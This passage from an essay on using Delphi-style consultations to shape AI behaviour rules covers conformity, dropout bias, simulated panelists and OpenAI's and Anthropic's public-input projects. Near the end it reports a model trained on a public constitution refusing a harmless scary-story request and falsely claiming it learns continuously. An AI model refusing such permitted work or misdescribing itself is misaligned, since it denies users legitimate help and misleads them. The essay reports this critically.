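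Both halves changed their opinions to a similar degree. But in one of the questionnaire's two sections, the change in agreement differed between them, mainly because agreement fell among the experts who had seen only reasons. Reading arguments seems to have moved these experts in different directions. We would expect this if people judge arguments on their merits and start from different values. It is hard to explain as matching the group, because these experts couldn't see the group's answer.

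The result needs replication, since it appeared in only one section. The experiment also had no group that received statistics without reasons, so it shows the effect of removing the statistics but not of removing the reasons. The experts wanted both in the third round, though they tended to find the reasons somewhat more useful.

In most Delphis, the organizers remind panelists of their own previous ratings. *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies* (2018) reports a randomized trial in which some experts received no such reminder. They changed their ratings more often than the experts who were reminded, and the results suggested that they also moved further toward the group. Overall agreement increased by about the same amount with or without the reminder.

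Some of these extra changes may come from forgetting. An expert who can't remember whether she gave an item a 6 or a 7 may change her rating without meaning to. Leaving out the reminder probably didn't improve anyone's arguments, so if a panelist's final rating depends on whether the form shows her old one, part of the change has nothing to do with the item's merits.

Policy panels provide weaker but more realistic evidence. *Policy experts' propensity to change their opinion along Delphi rounds* (Makkonen, Hujala and Uusivuori, 2016) studied a Delphi on reforms to farming and forestry policy, in which panelists saw both numbers and arguments. The majority's position encouraged panelists to change their opinions. Panelists who responded to the arguments in extreme terms tended to keep their original view, as did representatives of interest groups.

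This pattern could mean that the majority mainly sways people who don't feel strongly about the arguments. But because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to see different majorities, it could also mean that the majority had better arguments, or that outlying ratings drifted toward the middle on their own. The interest groups suggest that people may stand firm for reasons other than the arguments. A farmers' lobbyist who keeps rating a subsidy 9 may have weighed every objection or may be following an employer's instructions.

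### Conformity in moral judgment

Experiments outside Delphi have tested whether people conform on moral questions. *Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn, 2023) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines after a group of actors had given wrong answers. Asch's participants also gave the wrong answer in about a third of trials. Most of those who conformed told him that they thought they must have misread the task or that they didn't want to seem different from the group.

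The new study replaced the lines with moral dilemmas and moved the group to a video call. Half of the 120 adults answered alone, and half answered after four actors who unanimously took the less popular side on eight dilemmas. The actors had a statistically significant effect on four dilemmas, and the difference was in the same direction on the other four. No one who answered alone thought it acceptable to kill a healthy patient and give his organs to five others, but 15% of those who answered after the actors had approved of it did.

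Most participants resisted the actors on that question, but 15% sided with them, which is a lot given that nobody in the other group held that view. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues did not record people's judgments before the call or ask why they answered as they did. Some may have decided the others were right, while others may only have wanted to avoid an awkward moment on camera.

Delphi participants don't see each other on camera, which may reduce conformity. In one experiment, people conformed on moral questions when everyone answered aloud, but not when they read the group's answers on a screen and replied by computer. But other studies have found conformity with written feedback. In *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory had 363 online participants rate moral decisions alone and then again after seeing other people's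 ratings, much like a two-round Delphi. Participants tended to move toward the group.

People's moral ratings can shift even when they see only a count of earlier answers, not a group average. Researchers at Duke University showed people online a story about a family who eat their dead dog, and asked how wrong this was on a scale from 0 to 10. Some participants first read that 58 earlier participants had found it morally condemnable, while others read that 58 had found it acceptable. Both statements were true, but the researchers left out how many people had answered in total. The mean rating was 7.09 in the first group and 5.80 in the second. A story about passengers who throw an injured man off a sinking lifeboat produced a similar gap. An organizer could therefore slant a panel's ratings by choosing which true numbers to report.

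In a second experiment, the Duke researchers presented an argument along with the number of earlier participants who held a view. In the lifeboat case, some people read that 75 earlier participants had condemned the act because nobody has the right to decide who dies. Others read that 75 had condemned it as a horrible murder by barbaric passengers. Matching versions favored the act. The calm arguments moved ratings about one point on average in the intended direction. The emotional ones moved them less than 0.3 points, even though the number was the same.

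If people had responded only to the number, the two kinds of argument should have worked equally well. The quality of the reasons apparently mattered, and an angry outburst may even have weakened the effect of the number, which had moved ratings by about 0.6 points in the first experiment. But no group read an argument without a number. Each person also gave only one rating, so the experiment shows a difference between groups, not whether anyone changed their mind.

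Researchers disagree about how well moral convictions resist pressure. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* notes that majority pressure on trivial matters often causes only superficial, passing changes, and that people seem to conform less when important values are at stake. *Moral conformity in a digital world* describes a study in which people conformed less on moral norms than on norms of decency or social convention. It also cites evidence that people follow majorities who refuse to sacrifice one person for several others, but not majorities who accept it. In the video-call experiment, however, three of the four significant effects moved people toward accepting the action with the better overall outcome.

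People probably hold their views on whether a model may write campaign speeches relatively weakly. Few people see such a rule as central to their moral identity, so a developer shouldn't expect panelists to defend their first rating as firmly as they would a view on torture.

### Signs of persuasion

If a dissenter moves from 3 to 7 and cites the argument that small campaigns can't afford speechwriters, the developer can check that explanation against her other judgments. If the argument persuaded her, she should also be more favorable to a clause that lets the model draft leaflets for small campaigns, and less favorable to a speech for a candidate with a large staff. Someone who made up the explanation afterward has less reason to be consistent. The developer can also randomly vary which arguments panelists read. If those who read about speechwriters move more than those who read an irrelevant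 argument, while both groups see the same median, the argument caused the additional movement.

A private follow-up some weeks later can identify panelists who changed their answers without changing their minds, but it is less useful for detecting informational influence. A panelist who sincerely took the median as evidence will probably still believe it two months later, even if it was wrong. A lasting change is therefore evidence against normative pressure, but it doesn't prove that anyone learned anything about the clause.

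Movement against the majority is harder to explain as conformity of either kind. On the panel of ten, suppose that one of the eight supporters drops from 8 to 5 after reading the election official's account of manipulative leaflets. She has moved away from the median even though she could see it. Some people will make such moves by chance, so the developer again needs a retest group for comparison. Even if everyone on a panel moves toward the majority, that doesn't show that they conformed, because the majority may have had the better case.

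The order of the feedback could make all of these signs easier to interpret. A developer could show the panel the arguments first, collect new ratings, and only then show the median and ask again. A panelist who changes her rating before she sees the median can't be copying it. But she could still guess the majority view if she reads eight comments in favor of the clause and two against, so the developer should give each side the same space and leave out how many people made each point.

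## Who drops out between rounds, and what does that do to the result?

A panelist who disagrees with the majority can also stop replying. Suppose the panel of ten receives a second questionnaire on the political-content clause. The two people who gave the clause a 3 don't reply, and the other eight repeat their ratings of 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9. The mean rises from 7.1 to 8.1, the standard deviation falls from 2.17 to 0.78, and the clause passes with 100% support.

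The spread shrinks even more than when all ten people moved halfway to the mean, which left a standard deviation of 1.08. A developer who compares only the two histograms will think the panel has come to agree, and would need to compare each person's two ratings to see that nobody changed their rating.

### When losing people does harm

Dropout biases a result only if the people who leave would have answered differently from those who stay. Someone who leaves because she changed jobs is probably no more likely than anyone else to have given the clause a 3. On a large panel, random losses like this make the percentages less precise but leave them roughly the same.

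On a small panel, even random losses can decide the outcome. There are 45 ways to lose two people from the panel of ten, and 17 of them include at least one dissenter. Losing one is enough for the clause to pass, because a single 3 among the eight remaining ratings is 12.5%, under the developer's 15% limit. So if two panelists left for reasons unrelated to the clause, it would have a 38% chance of passing.

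A larger panel doesn't correct the bias that arises when people leave because of their opinions. Suppose that 650 people out of 1,000 support a clause, and that 90% of the supporters but only 70% of the opponents return for the second round. The panel now has 585 supporters and 245 opponents, so support rises from 65% to 70.5% and passes a 70% threshold even if nobody changes their mind. The overall return rate is still 83%. Williamson and colleagues suggest that about 80% in each group of participants is usually satisfactory.

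Dropout can also be correlated with opinion when nobody leaves over a disagreement. For example, if patients drop out more often than doctors because they are ill, and the two groups value different things, the combined result shifts toward the doctors' view.

### How many people leave

Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019), in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates in COS Delphi surveys*, collected figures from 31 studies that had chosen core outcome sets (COS), the outcomes that every trial of a condition should measure. In 25 of the 31, at least 80% of the people invited to the second round of voting completed it. The other six ranged from 45% to 71%. Many studies had several panels, and the rates for individual panels varied more:

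| Type of panel | Number of panels | Share completing the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians from one discipline | 19 | 52% to 100% |
| Clinicians from several disciplines | 20 | 53% to 100% |
| Patients and the public | 18 | 24% to 94% |
| Mixed | 8 | 50% to 100% |
| Researchers, funders or companies | 7 | 74% to 100% |

The response rate was about 1.4 percentage points lower for every ten extra questionnaire items and about 4 points lower for every 50 extra panel members. The number of rounds made no significant difference, but Gargon and colleagues analyzed only the second round, so their data can't show how many people drop out in a third or fourth.

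A study can lose many more participants than its second-round figures show. In *Core outcomes in neonatology*, Webbe, Duffy and colleagues (2019) asked parents, former patients and professionals to rate more than 100 outcomes for research on newborns in intensive or special care. Each of the three rounds took about 20 minutes.

| Group | Started round 1 | Finished round 1 | Finished round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
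| Parents and former patients | 244 | 111 | 53 |
| Nurses and therapists | 53 | 44 | 33 |
| Doctors | 83 | 74 | 59 |
| Researchers | 34 | 31 | 28 |
| Total | 414 | 260 | 173 |

Parents and former patients made up 59% of the people who started and 31% of those who finished. But most of the dropouts, 154 of 241, gave up during the first questionnaire, so a one-shot survey of the same length would have lost them too.

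Webbe and colleagues limited the effect of parents dropping out by requiring an outcome to reach 70% in each group, so the doctors could not outvote the parents who remained. This rule doesn't help if the parents who left disagreed with those who stayed.

### Do dissenters leave more often?

Many writers on Delphi say that dissenters may leave between rounds more often than others. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2011 that people with minority opinions "may be more likely to drop out", and Nasa and colleagues wrote in 2026 that those who withdraw may be "more dissenting". The idea is plausible, since someone who learns that she is outnumbered may decide that a second questionnaire is a waste of her time, but neither paper cites data for it.

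Organizers could test it, because people who leave after the first round have already rated everything once. In 2017, Williamson and colleagues knew of only one core outcome study that had compared the first-round ratings of people who left with those of people who stayed. That study averaged each person's ratings across all outcomes and plotted the averages for the two groups. Williamson and colleagues point out that opposite differences cancel out in such an average. On a panel rating two clauses, someone who gives the political-content clause a 3 and a privacy clause a 9 has the same average as someone who gives both a 6. Comparing the groups clause by clause avoids this, but with dozens of clauses some differences will appear by chance.

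Webbe and colleagues compared how people who took part only in the first round and people who took part in all three rated each outcome. The two groups rated 19 outcomes differently after a strict statistical correction for the number of tests. The correction made even one false positive unlikely, so the groups really did differ. For 17 of the 19, the difference didn't affect whether the outcome met the consensus rule. The researchers took the other two to a final meeting, where 16 people discussed them before voting.

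This is good evidence that people who leave a Delphi can have different priorities from those who stay, but much weaker evidence that being in the minority drives people out. Most of those who left were parents and former patients, whose first-round ratings already differed considerably from the doctors' (the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.51). The people who gave up during the first questionnaire had not yet seen anyone else's ratings, so they can't have left because they were outnumbered.

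*The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features* comes closer to testing that explanation. Half of its expert panel saw only reasons, the other half saw reasons and summary statistics, and more experts dropped out of the half that saw the statistics. We would expect this if some experts left after learning that they were in the minority. However, the statistics also gave people more to read, and experts who saw that they were comfortably in the majority may have decided that their second rating wasn't needed. Comparing the first-round ratings of the experts who left each half would help to separate these explanations.

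The difference in dropout also makes it harder to explain why agreement changed differently in the experiment's two halves. If dissenters were more likely to leave the half that saw the statistics, their leaving caused some of the gap in agreement, and the statistics had less influence on the people who stayed than the gap suggests.

### How wrong could the result be?

A developer who doesn't know why people left can still calculate the worst case. Suppose that 272 people start a Delphi, about as many as in a recent expert study of AI risk, and that 214 finish. Suppose also that 80% of the finishers, or 171 people, support a clause. (The 80% is invented for the example.) The 58 people who left might all have opposed the clause or all have supported it, which gives these limits:

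lowest possible support = 171 / 272 = 63%

highest possible support = (171 + 58) / 272 = 84%

The gap between the limits equals the share of people lost, here 21 percentage points, however many finishers agree. With a 70% threshold, the developer can't be certain that the original panel would have passed the clause. Certainty would require support from 191 of the 214 finishers (89%).

The worst case is usually too pessimistic, since it's unlikely that everyone who left held the same view. It's more useful to calculate how many of the leavers would have to support the clause for support to reach 70% of the original panel, which here is 20 of the 58, or 34%. The developer can then check how many of them supported it in the first round. If 35 did, the result is fairly safe, but if only ten did, it probably depends on their absence.

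The same arithmetic applies to people who never answer at all, so one-shot surveys have this problem too. *Two different invitation approaches for consecutive rounds of a Delphi survey* (Boel, Navarro-Compán and colleagues, 2021) invited 376 patients and experts to a Delphi on a form of spinal arthritis. All of them had volunteered or heard about the project in advance, but only 232 (62%) completed the first round. If the survey had stopped there and 80% of respondents had supported some proposal, support among everyone invited could have been anywhere from 49% to 88%. Losses can be greater when the invitations are cold. *A Delphi survey to determine how educational interventions for evidence-based practice should be reported* approached 105 people, of whom 36 accepted and 27 answered all four rounds. Far more people were therefore lost before the first question (69) than after it (nine).

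A Delphi has this initial non-response as well as later dropout. Among people whom Boel and colleagues invited back only if they had completed the previous round, 65% answered the first round and 46% remained at the end. If the same 80% support came from that 46%, support among everyone invited could be anywhere from 37% to 91%. People who never answered are harder to study than those who dropped out later, because they left no ratings to compare. But the group median can't have put them off, since they never saw it.

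### Keeping people, or at least their answers

The figures from Gargon and colleagues suggest that shortening the questionnaire would help only modestly. Cutting a list of 60 clauses to 30 would raise the response rate by about 4 points, if the length of the list is the cause. Some studies with long lists kept most of their participants. The one with the most items in their review, 148, kept 86%. *Defining and evaluating novel procedures for involving patients in Core Outcome Set research* describes a Delphi on tinnitus that kept 85% of its patients and 90% of its professionals with a list of 66 outcomes, which patients had helped to write in plain language.

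Organizers can also start with a long list and drop items after the first round. This shortens later questionnaires, but participants can't reconsider the dropped items after seeing how others rated them. Williamson and colleagues suggest looser criteria for keeping items in the early rounds. For example, if patients rate an outcome highly and everyone else rates it poorly, the others might change their minds after seeing the patients' ratings. In a study of surgery for cancer of the esophagus, an outcome was kept after the first round if at least half of either the patients or the professionals rated it 7 to 9, and no more than 15% of that same group rated it 1 to 3. The 70% threshold applied only at the end.

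Payment should help keep people who would otherwise leave because they are busy or bored. It's less clear that it would keep someone who thinks her view has already lost, and it might keep people who then copy the median to finish quickly. *Patient participation in Delphi surveys to develop core outcome sets* (Barrington, Young and Williamson, 2021) found that studies differed in whether they used incentives, but they also differed in topic, recruitment and reminders, so a simple comparison wouldn't show what payment does. Studies that recruited patients through treatment centers seemed to get better response rates. Williamson and colleagues recommend personal reminders, phone calls, and thanking participants by name in the publication.

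Sinha and colleagues suggest naming participants in the publication only if they completed every round or agreed to the final statement. Requiring agreement can backfire because it penalizes dissent, whereas requiring completion rewards persistence. They also suggest telling participants that if people leave because they feel outnumbered, the study will overstate how much the group agreed. This is safer, takes only a paragraph, and gives dissenters a reason to complete the second questionnaire even if they don't expect their view to win.

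When people leave anyway, the developer can carry their last answers forward. On the panel of ten, this restores the two 3s, and the clause fails as it did in the first round. The method assumes that the people who left would not have changed their minds, which is often wrong, since they never saw the arguments that might have persuaded them. So it shouldn't replace the finishers' result. If a clause passes among the finishers but fails with the missing answers carried forward, the developer should report both results.

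Inviting everyone back is better still, because some of the missing people will answer for themselves. Boel and colleagues tested this by randomly dividing their participants into two groups. The first group received each new questionnaire only if they had completed the previous one, while the second received all three regardless. In the final round, 46% of the first group and 61% of the second responded. Both groups chose the same outcomes, except for one that passed only in the second group.

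Boel and colleagues conclude that inviting people back after they skip a round doesn't influence the final result. That is a little too strong for a study with about 100 finishers in each half and a list of 12 outcomes, especially as they didn't test the differences statistically. The experiment suggests that people who had skipped a round didn't hold very different views on that subject. It can't show what the 39% who missed the final round thought, or whether people would be as willing to return to a more divisive topic. But the wider invitation seems a sensible default, since it brought in more people and did no visible harm.

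People who skip the first round and join in the second cause two problems. They usually see the group's earlier ratings before giving their own, so the developer never learns what they thought independently. They can also hide dropout. *Developing a core outcome set for interventions to improve discharge from mental health inpatient services* reported 1.4% attrition because its panel went from 69 people to 68, but five people had left and four had joined, so the panel had lost 7% of its original members. The number of service users and family members also fell from 22 to 18, while the number of researchers rose from 26 to 30.

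A developer can solve both problems by asking newcomers to rate every clause before they see any feedback, and by counting arrivals separately from departures. *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* (Hunter, Webster and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for a Delphi that would admit newcomers to its second round. The researchers intended to compare the ratings of people who left with those of people who stayed, and to check whether the chosen items would change if they counted only people who had answered both rounds. A developer could also send people who stop replying a short questionnaire with just the disputed clauses and a question about why they left.

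### Could language models take their place?

Some researchers have proposed using language models as panelists, which would avoid having to recruit people and persuade them to return. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) combined Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with panels of six senior experts, intending the model to support the experts rather than replace them. Working from public evidence, Gemini reproduced 95% of the conclusions in six published sources of expert consensus, on subjects such as insomnia and back pain. It also agreed in direction with a new panel on 95% of the insomnia questions.

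These results have limited relevance to dropout. The hybrid panels, which gave advice on endurance and strength training, answered only once, so nobody could drop out between rounds. Speed and Metwally barred Gemini from consulting anything published after the original studies, but its training data may have included those studies' conclusions. Predicting what experts agreed on is also a different task from reproducing the objections of the person who disagreed.

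In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the human panelists with a language model playing five expert personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Another instance of the model summarized the answers between rounds. To check accuracy, they asked panels to predict how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models from 2025, the predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real success rates. Those tests used a single round, so they don't show whether more rounds improve accuracy. In separate two-round tests, the model panels agreed with human experts on most estimates of cyber risk and near-term sea-level rise but diverged on long-range projections.

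Newer models may well do better on such estimates, but there are good reasons to doubt that the results carry over to values. Lorenz and Fritz could compare predicted success rates with real ones, and nobody can check a rating of the political-content clause that way. The personas also disagreed too little. On a set of ransomware estimates, different personas on the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 points after feedback. The same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points after feedback. Lorenz and Fritz note that simulations of survey respondents have the same fault, with realistic averages but too little variation. A developer who fills two empty seats with such personas might not recover the dissent lost when the panelists dropped out.

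If the developer has trained the model to follow its behavior specification, a simulated election official will also judge the clause partly by the standards of the specification under review. This circularity doesn't arise with sea levels. Even an accurate simulation wouldn't give the real official a say in the rule, and having a say is part of what makes a consultation fair.

Simulated panelists might still be useful for finding ambiguous wording or objections that nobody on the panel has raised. A developer who wants to use them to fill in missing ratings could first test them on panelists who stayed. The developer would give the model each panelist's first-round ratings and comments, along with the feedback that panelist received, and have it predict the second-round ratings. If the predictions were no closer to the actual second-round ratings than the first-round ratings were, the developer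 would do better to carry forward the first-round ratings of those who left.

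## What have single-visit consultations on AI behavior produced?

A developer that consults people in a single visit doesn't lose participants between rounds, but it can't go back and ask them whether it understood their answers. Three consultations on AI behavior have worked this way. OpenAI had people rank a model's responses, Anthropic and a partner organization let people propose principles and vote on one another's, and the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, had a chatbot interview people about their values. In the last two, participants also saw other participants' ideas.

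### OpenAI's survey: from rankings to rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, with about a third of the participants living in the US. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI had picked prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the ideal response. One prompt asked for a steamy novella about honeymooners on Santorini, with explicit language allowed. Each prompt came with four responses, one from GPT-4o and three that OpenAI had generated to cover a range of realistic opinions. Participants ranked the four, explained their ranking, scored some grading criteria that OpenAI had drafted, and wrote criteria of their own.

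This follows the order Rawls recommended, with verdicts on particular cases first and rules afterward. To find where the verdicts departed from the existing rules, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its leading models at the time, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

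The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how much the participants disagreed with one another. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would score 50%, and the highest possible score would depend on that disagreement. Suppose that on every pair of responses, 80% of people prefer the same one. A specification that always sides with the majority would then score exactly 80%, and no rewording could raise the score. But a specification could also score 80% if participants were unanimous and it contradicted them on every fifth pair, in which case it would need a good deal of rewriting. Anyone can tell these cases apart using the data OpenAI published, because two randomly chosen participants would agree on 68% of pairs in the first case and on all of them in the second.

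The ranking model is also an imperfect stand-in for the specification. OpenAI had already trained it on human preference data, and acknowledges that this probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than the specification.

OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported each one. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher couldn't read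 comments from a million people.

Both methods must infer a general rule from a verdict on a case, and many rules fit the same verdict. Someone who gives top rank to a rousing speech for Candidate X may think that models should write any political content on request, or only content for a broad audience, or only if they would do the same for the other candidate, or she may just have liked the prose. Her written reasons narrow down the possibilities but rarely settle the question. OpenAI calls this step "not an exact science" and says that getting the ground truth would require going back to ask people about the proposed change and its effects, which it did not do.

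### Adopted, deferred and rejected

OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks the survey couldn't detect. OpenAI says that, in general, proposals to change rules with higher authority are less likely to succeed. The rule on political manipulation has the highest level of authority, so the public had the least influence over the kind of rule where OpenAI thought a mistake would matter most.

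In response to this survey, the reviewers clarified that rule. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on any topic, including a particular politician, party or campaign, so a model can write a speech for Candidate X. OpenAI counted the change as a clarification because it thought the participants wanted what the rule already meant.

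Many participants also wanted the model to tailor political content to particular people. OpenAI rejected this because it risked individualized political targeting on a large scale. The change would also have conflicted with OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions*, which forbid campaigns from using its products to create individualized or segmented messages for distribution, even if a person checks each message before it goes out.

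A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but deferred the change until it had better safeguards. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) still restricts erotica to special contexts, such as scientific or artistic ones, and says it is exploring how to allow more. The same edition includes an example where the model should agree to write a paragraph calling conversion therapy outdated and harmful, with a note that models may criticize pseudoscientific practices. This example fits one of the gaps in the survey, though the edition doesn't say where it came from.

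OpenAI had a good reason for rejecting tailored political content, but the participants never had a chance to consider it. They saw one request at a time, and a single personalized message to one voter looks harmless. OpenAI says the survey was designed to reveal preferences about specific prompts, without necessarily accounting for wider social effects such as mass persuasion. It says participants also judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. But a developer can dismiss almost any unwelcome answer by pointing to something the respondents weren't asked to consider.

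A short second visit would have tested whether OpenAI's argument changed participants' minds. OpenAI could have invited 300 of them back, shown them all the proposal to allow tailored content, and shown a random half its argument against the proposal. With 150 people in each half, the standard error of the difference in support would be about 6 percentage points, so a 15-point difference would probably be distinguishable from chance. If support had been that much lower among those who saw the argument, OpenAI could have said that people were more inclined to agree with its decision after hearing it. OpenAI could still have rejected the proposal if support had held up, but it would have had to say that it was overruling people who knew its reasons.

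Showing people rules is feasible. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behavior. The August survey still had the usual advantage of asking once, since its participants couldn't defer to a majority.

OpenAI credited the survey with several improvements in its September 2025 release notes, but did not mention it in the notes for the October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 updates. Those updates mostly concerned mental health, teenagers, and how models handle false premises and tool outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment, its name for this kind of research, but did not announce that it would return to the 2025 participants.

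### Collective Constitutional AI: the public writes the list

OpenAI's participants could only react to responses the company had selected. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the public to write the principles themselves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the results into a constitution and trained a model on it.

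Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. To qualify, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read a news article about it in the past four months. The researchers didn't expect this to bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest than discussing generative AI with friends or family, so the sample represents Americans who were already following the subject.

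The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers removed duplicates and anything hateful, unintelligible or impossible to put into practice through a constitution, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That left 275 statements, so a typical participant voted on roughly one in seven of them.

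The researchers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on the constitution that Anthropic was already using. They doubt that the seeds made a material difference, since only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. But at least five of those seven are recognizable in the public's constitution, including the ones against threats and against torture, slavery and cruelty. People presumably oppose torture without being prompted, but some of the overlap between the two constitutions, which Huang and colleagues put at about half of their concepts, was already in the seed statements.

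### How a statement got in

The researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, which in this case produced two. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that would agree, and then multiplies the shares:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

The score multiplies the two groups' shares of support so that a large group cannot outvote a small one. Statements had to score at least 0.723 to be included. Since neither share can exceed 1, a statement needed at least 72.3% support in each group, and the two shares had to average at least 85%. A clause on political content with 80% support in both groups would score 0.64 and fail, even though it would not be divisive.

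Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, so that the two texts would be comparable in training. The threshold therefore doesn't reflect any view about how much agreement is enough, and it would have been higher if Anthropic's constitution had been shorter.

Chance also had some influence near the threshold. The 275 statements received an average of about 139 votes each. If these were split evenly between the two groups, the standard error of a score near the threshold would be about 0.05. The median statement scored 0.70, less than half a standard error below the threshold, so many statements could have fallen on the other side of it with a different sample of voters.

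The rule also removed most of what people disagreed about. Two of the excluded statements, both written by the researchers as seeds, were that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither got enough support across the groups, so the constitution gives no guidance on balancing individual and collective interests, and a model trained on it has to balance them some other way. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address trade-offs between principles. Some of the surviving statements are too vague to guide anyone, such as the instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities".

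### What the public's constitution changed

The public's finished text has 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. More than half of the public's principles describe behavior to encourage, while Anthropic's text focuses on behavior to avoid. The public's text has no close match for Anthropic's principles about avoiding medical advice and staying suitable for children.

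Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. On most tests, the two performed about equally:

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions answered correctly | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics problems answered correctly | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

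The last two rows use the Elo system from chess, in which a 22-point lead means people would prefer the leading model about 53% of the time. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

This is decent evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It doesn't show that the model behaved as the participants wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution, and the participants never judged its answers.

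Some of those answers would probably have surprised the participants. One principle favored the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. People who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary may have been thinking of threats or creepy behavior, not ghost stories. Another principle favored responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the model answered that it was designed to learn continuously and became smarter with more data. The other model correctly answered that its knowledge didn't change after training. The public had also voted for several principles about honesty, so they probably didn't want the false answer.

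Huang and colleagues chose prompts they expected to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often such mistakes happened. But participants would catch this kind of mistake on a second visit. They wouldn't need to understand how the training worked. They could read the ghost-story refusal next to the principle that seems to have caused it, and say whether they still wanted the principle or wanted it reworded.

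### Between a survey and a Delphi

Polis has features of both ways of asking. Each person takes part once, as in a one-shot survey. But she reads other people's proposals and can add her own, as panelists do in the open first round of a traditional Delphi. Polis combines that round with the rating round, so participants don't need to return and none drop out between rounds.

The drawback of combining them is that the list keeps growing while people vote. An early participant might vote on the seeds and a few other statements and never see a proposal that someone submits the next day. In a Delphi, the organizers close the list before anyone rates it, so every panelist can consider every item.

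Polis also lacks the part of Delphi that is supposed to improve judgments. Participants vote on proposals that come without arguments, so someone who disagrees with one doesn't learn why anyone supports it. They had no later vote in which to change their minds and no chance to approve the final wording. Huang and colleagues suggest that deliberation could produce "a more reflective public voice", and that examples of model behavior would have helped participants connect abstract principles to results.

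### Moral graphs: an interview and a judgment

The Meaning Alignment Institute objected that many Polis statements are not values. Two people may agree that "the AI should be fun" for quite different reasons. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, therefore tried to find the reasons behind people's opinions before combining them. An OpenAI grant program for democratic input supported the work.

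They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot:

- A Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do.
- A parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework instead of sitting at his computer.
- Someone asks what weapons the rioters of January 6 used.

GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its response. If she offered a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked what she would consider in a real choice like that, or about a time she had lived by that value. It recorded the result as a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. One participant's criterion was whether the chatbot could help the girl find wiser, more experienced people in her life. Participants could edit their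 cards, and 97% of participants ended up with one.

The next step was to compare the values. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another, in a given context, if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, for instance because the first clarifies what was important about the second. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three of these and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority of the people who judged a pair said yes, the pair became a link in the "moral graph". In one link, the majority judged it wiser for a chatbot to help people articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of viewpoints.

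The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links, and the median participant took 15 minutes. Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages, to find the winning values. A value gains rank when people judge it wiser than another, and gains more if the other value ranks highly. So if people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the first judgment also raises D's rank.

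The researchers argue that this lets expertise rise to the top without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant said she had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This result concerns one value on one question, and only about 13 of the 60 conversations produced that value.

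### How firm is the graph?

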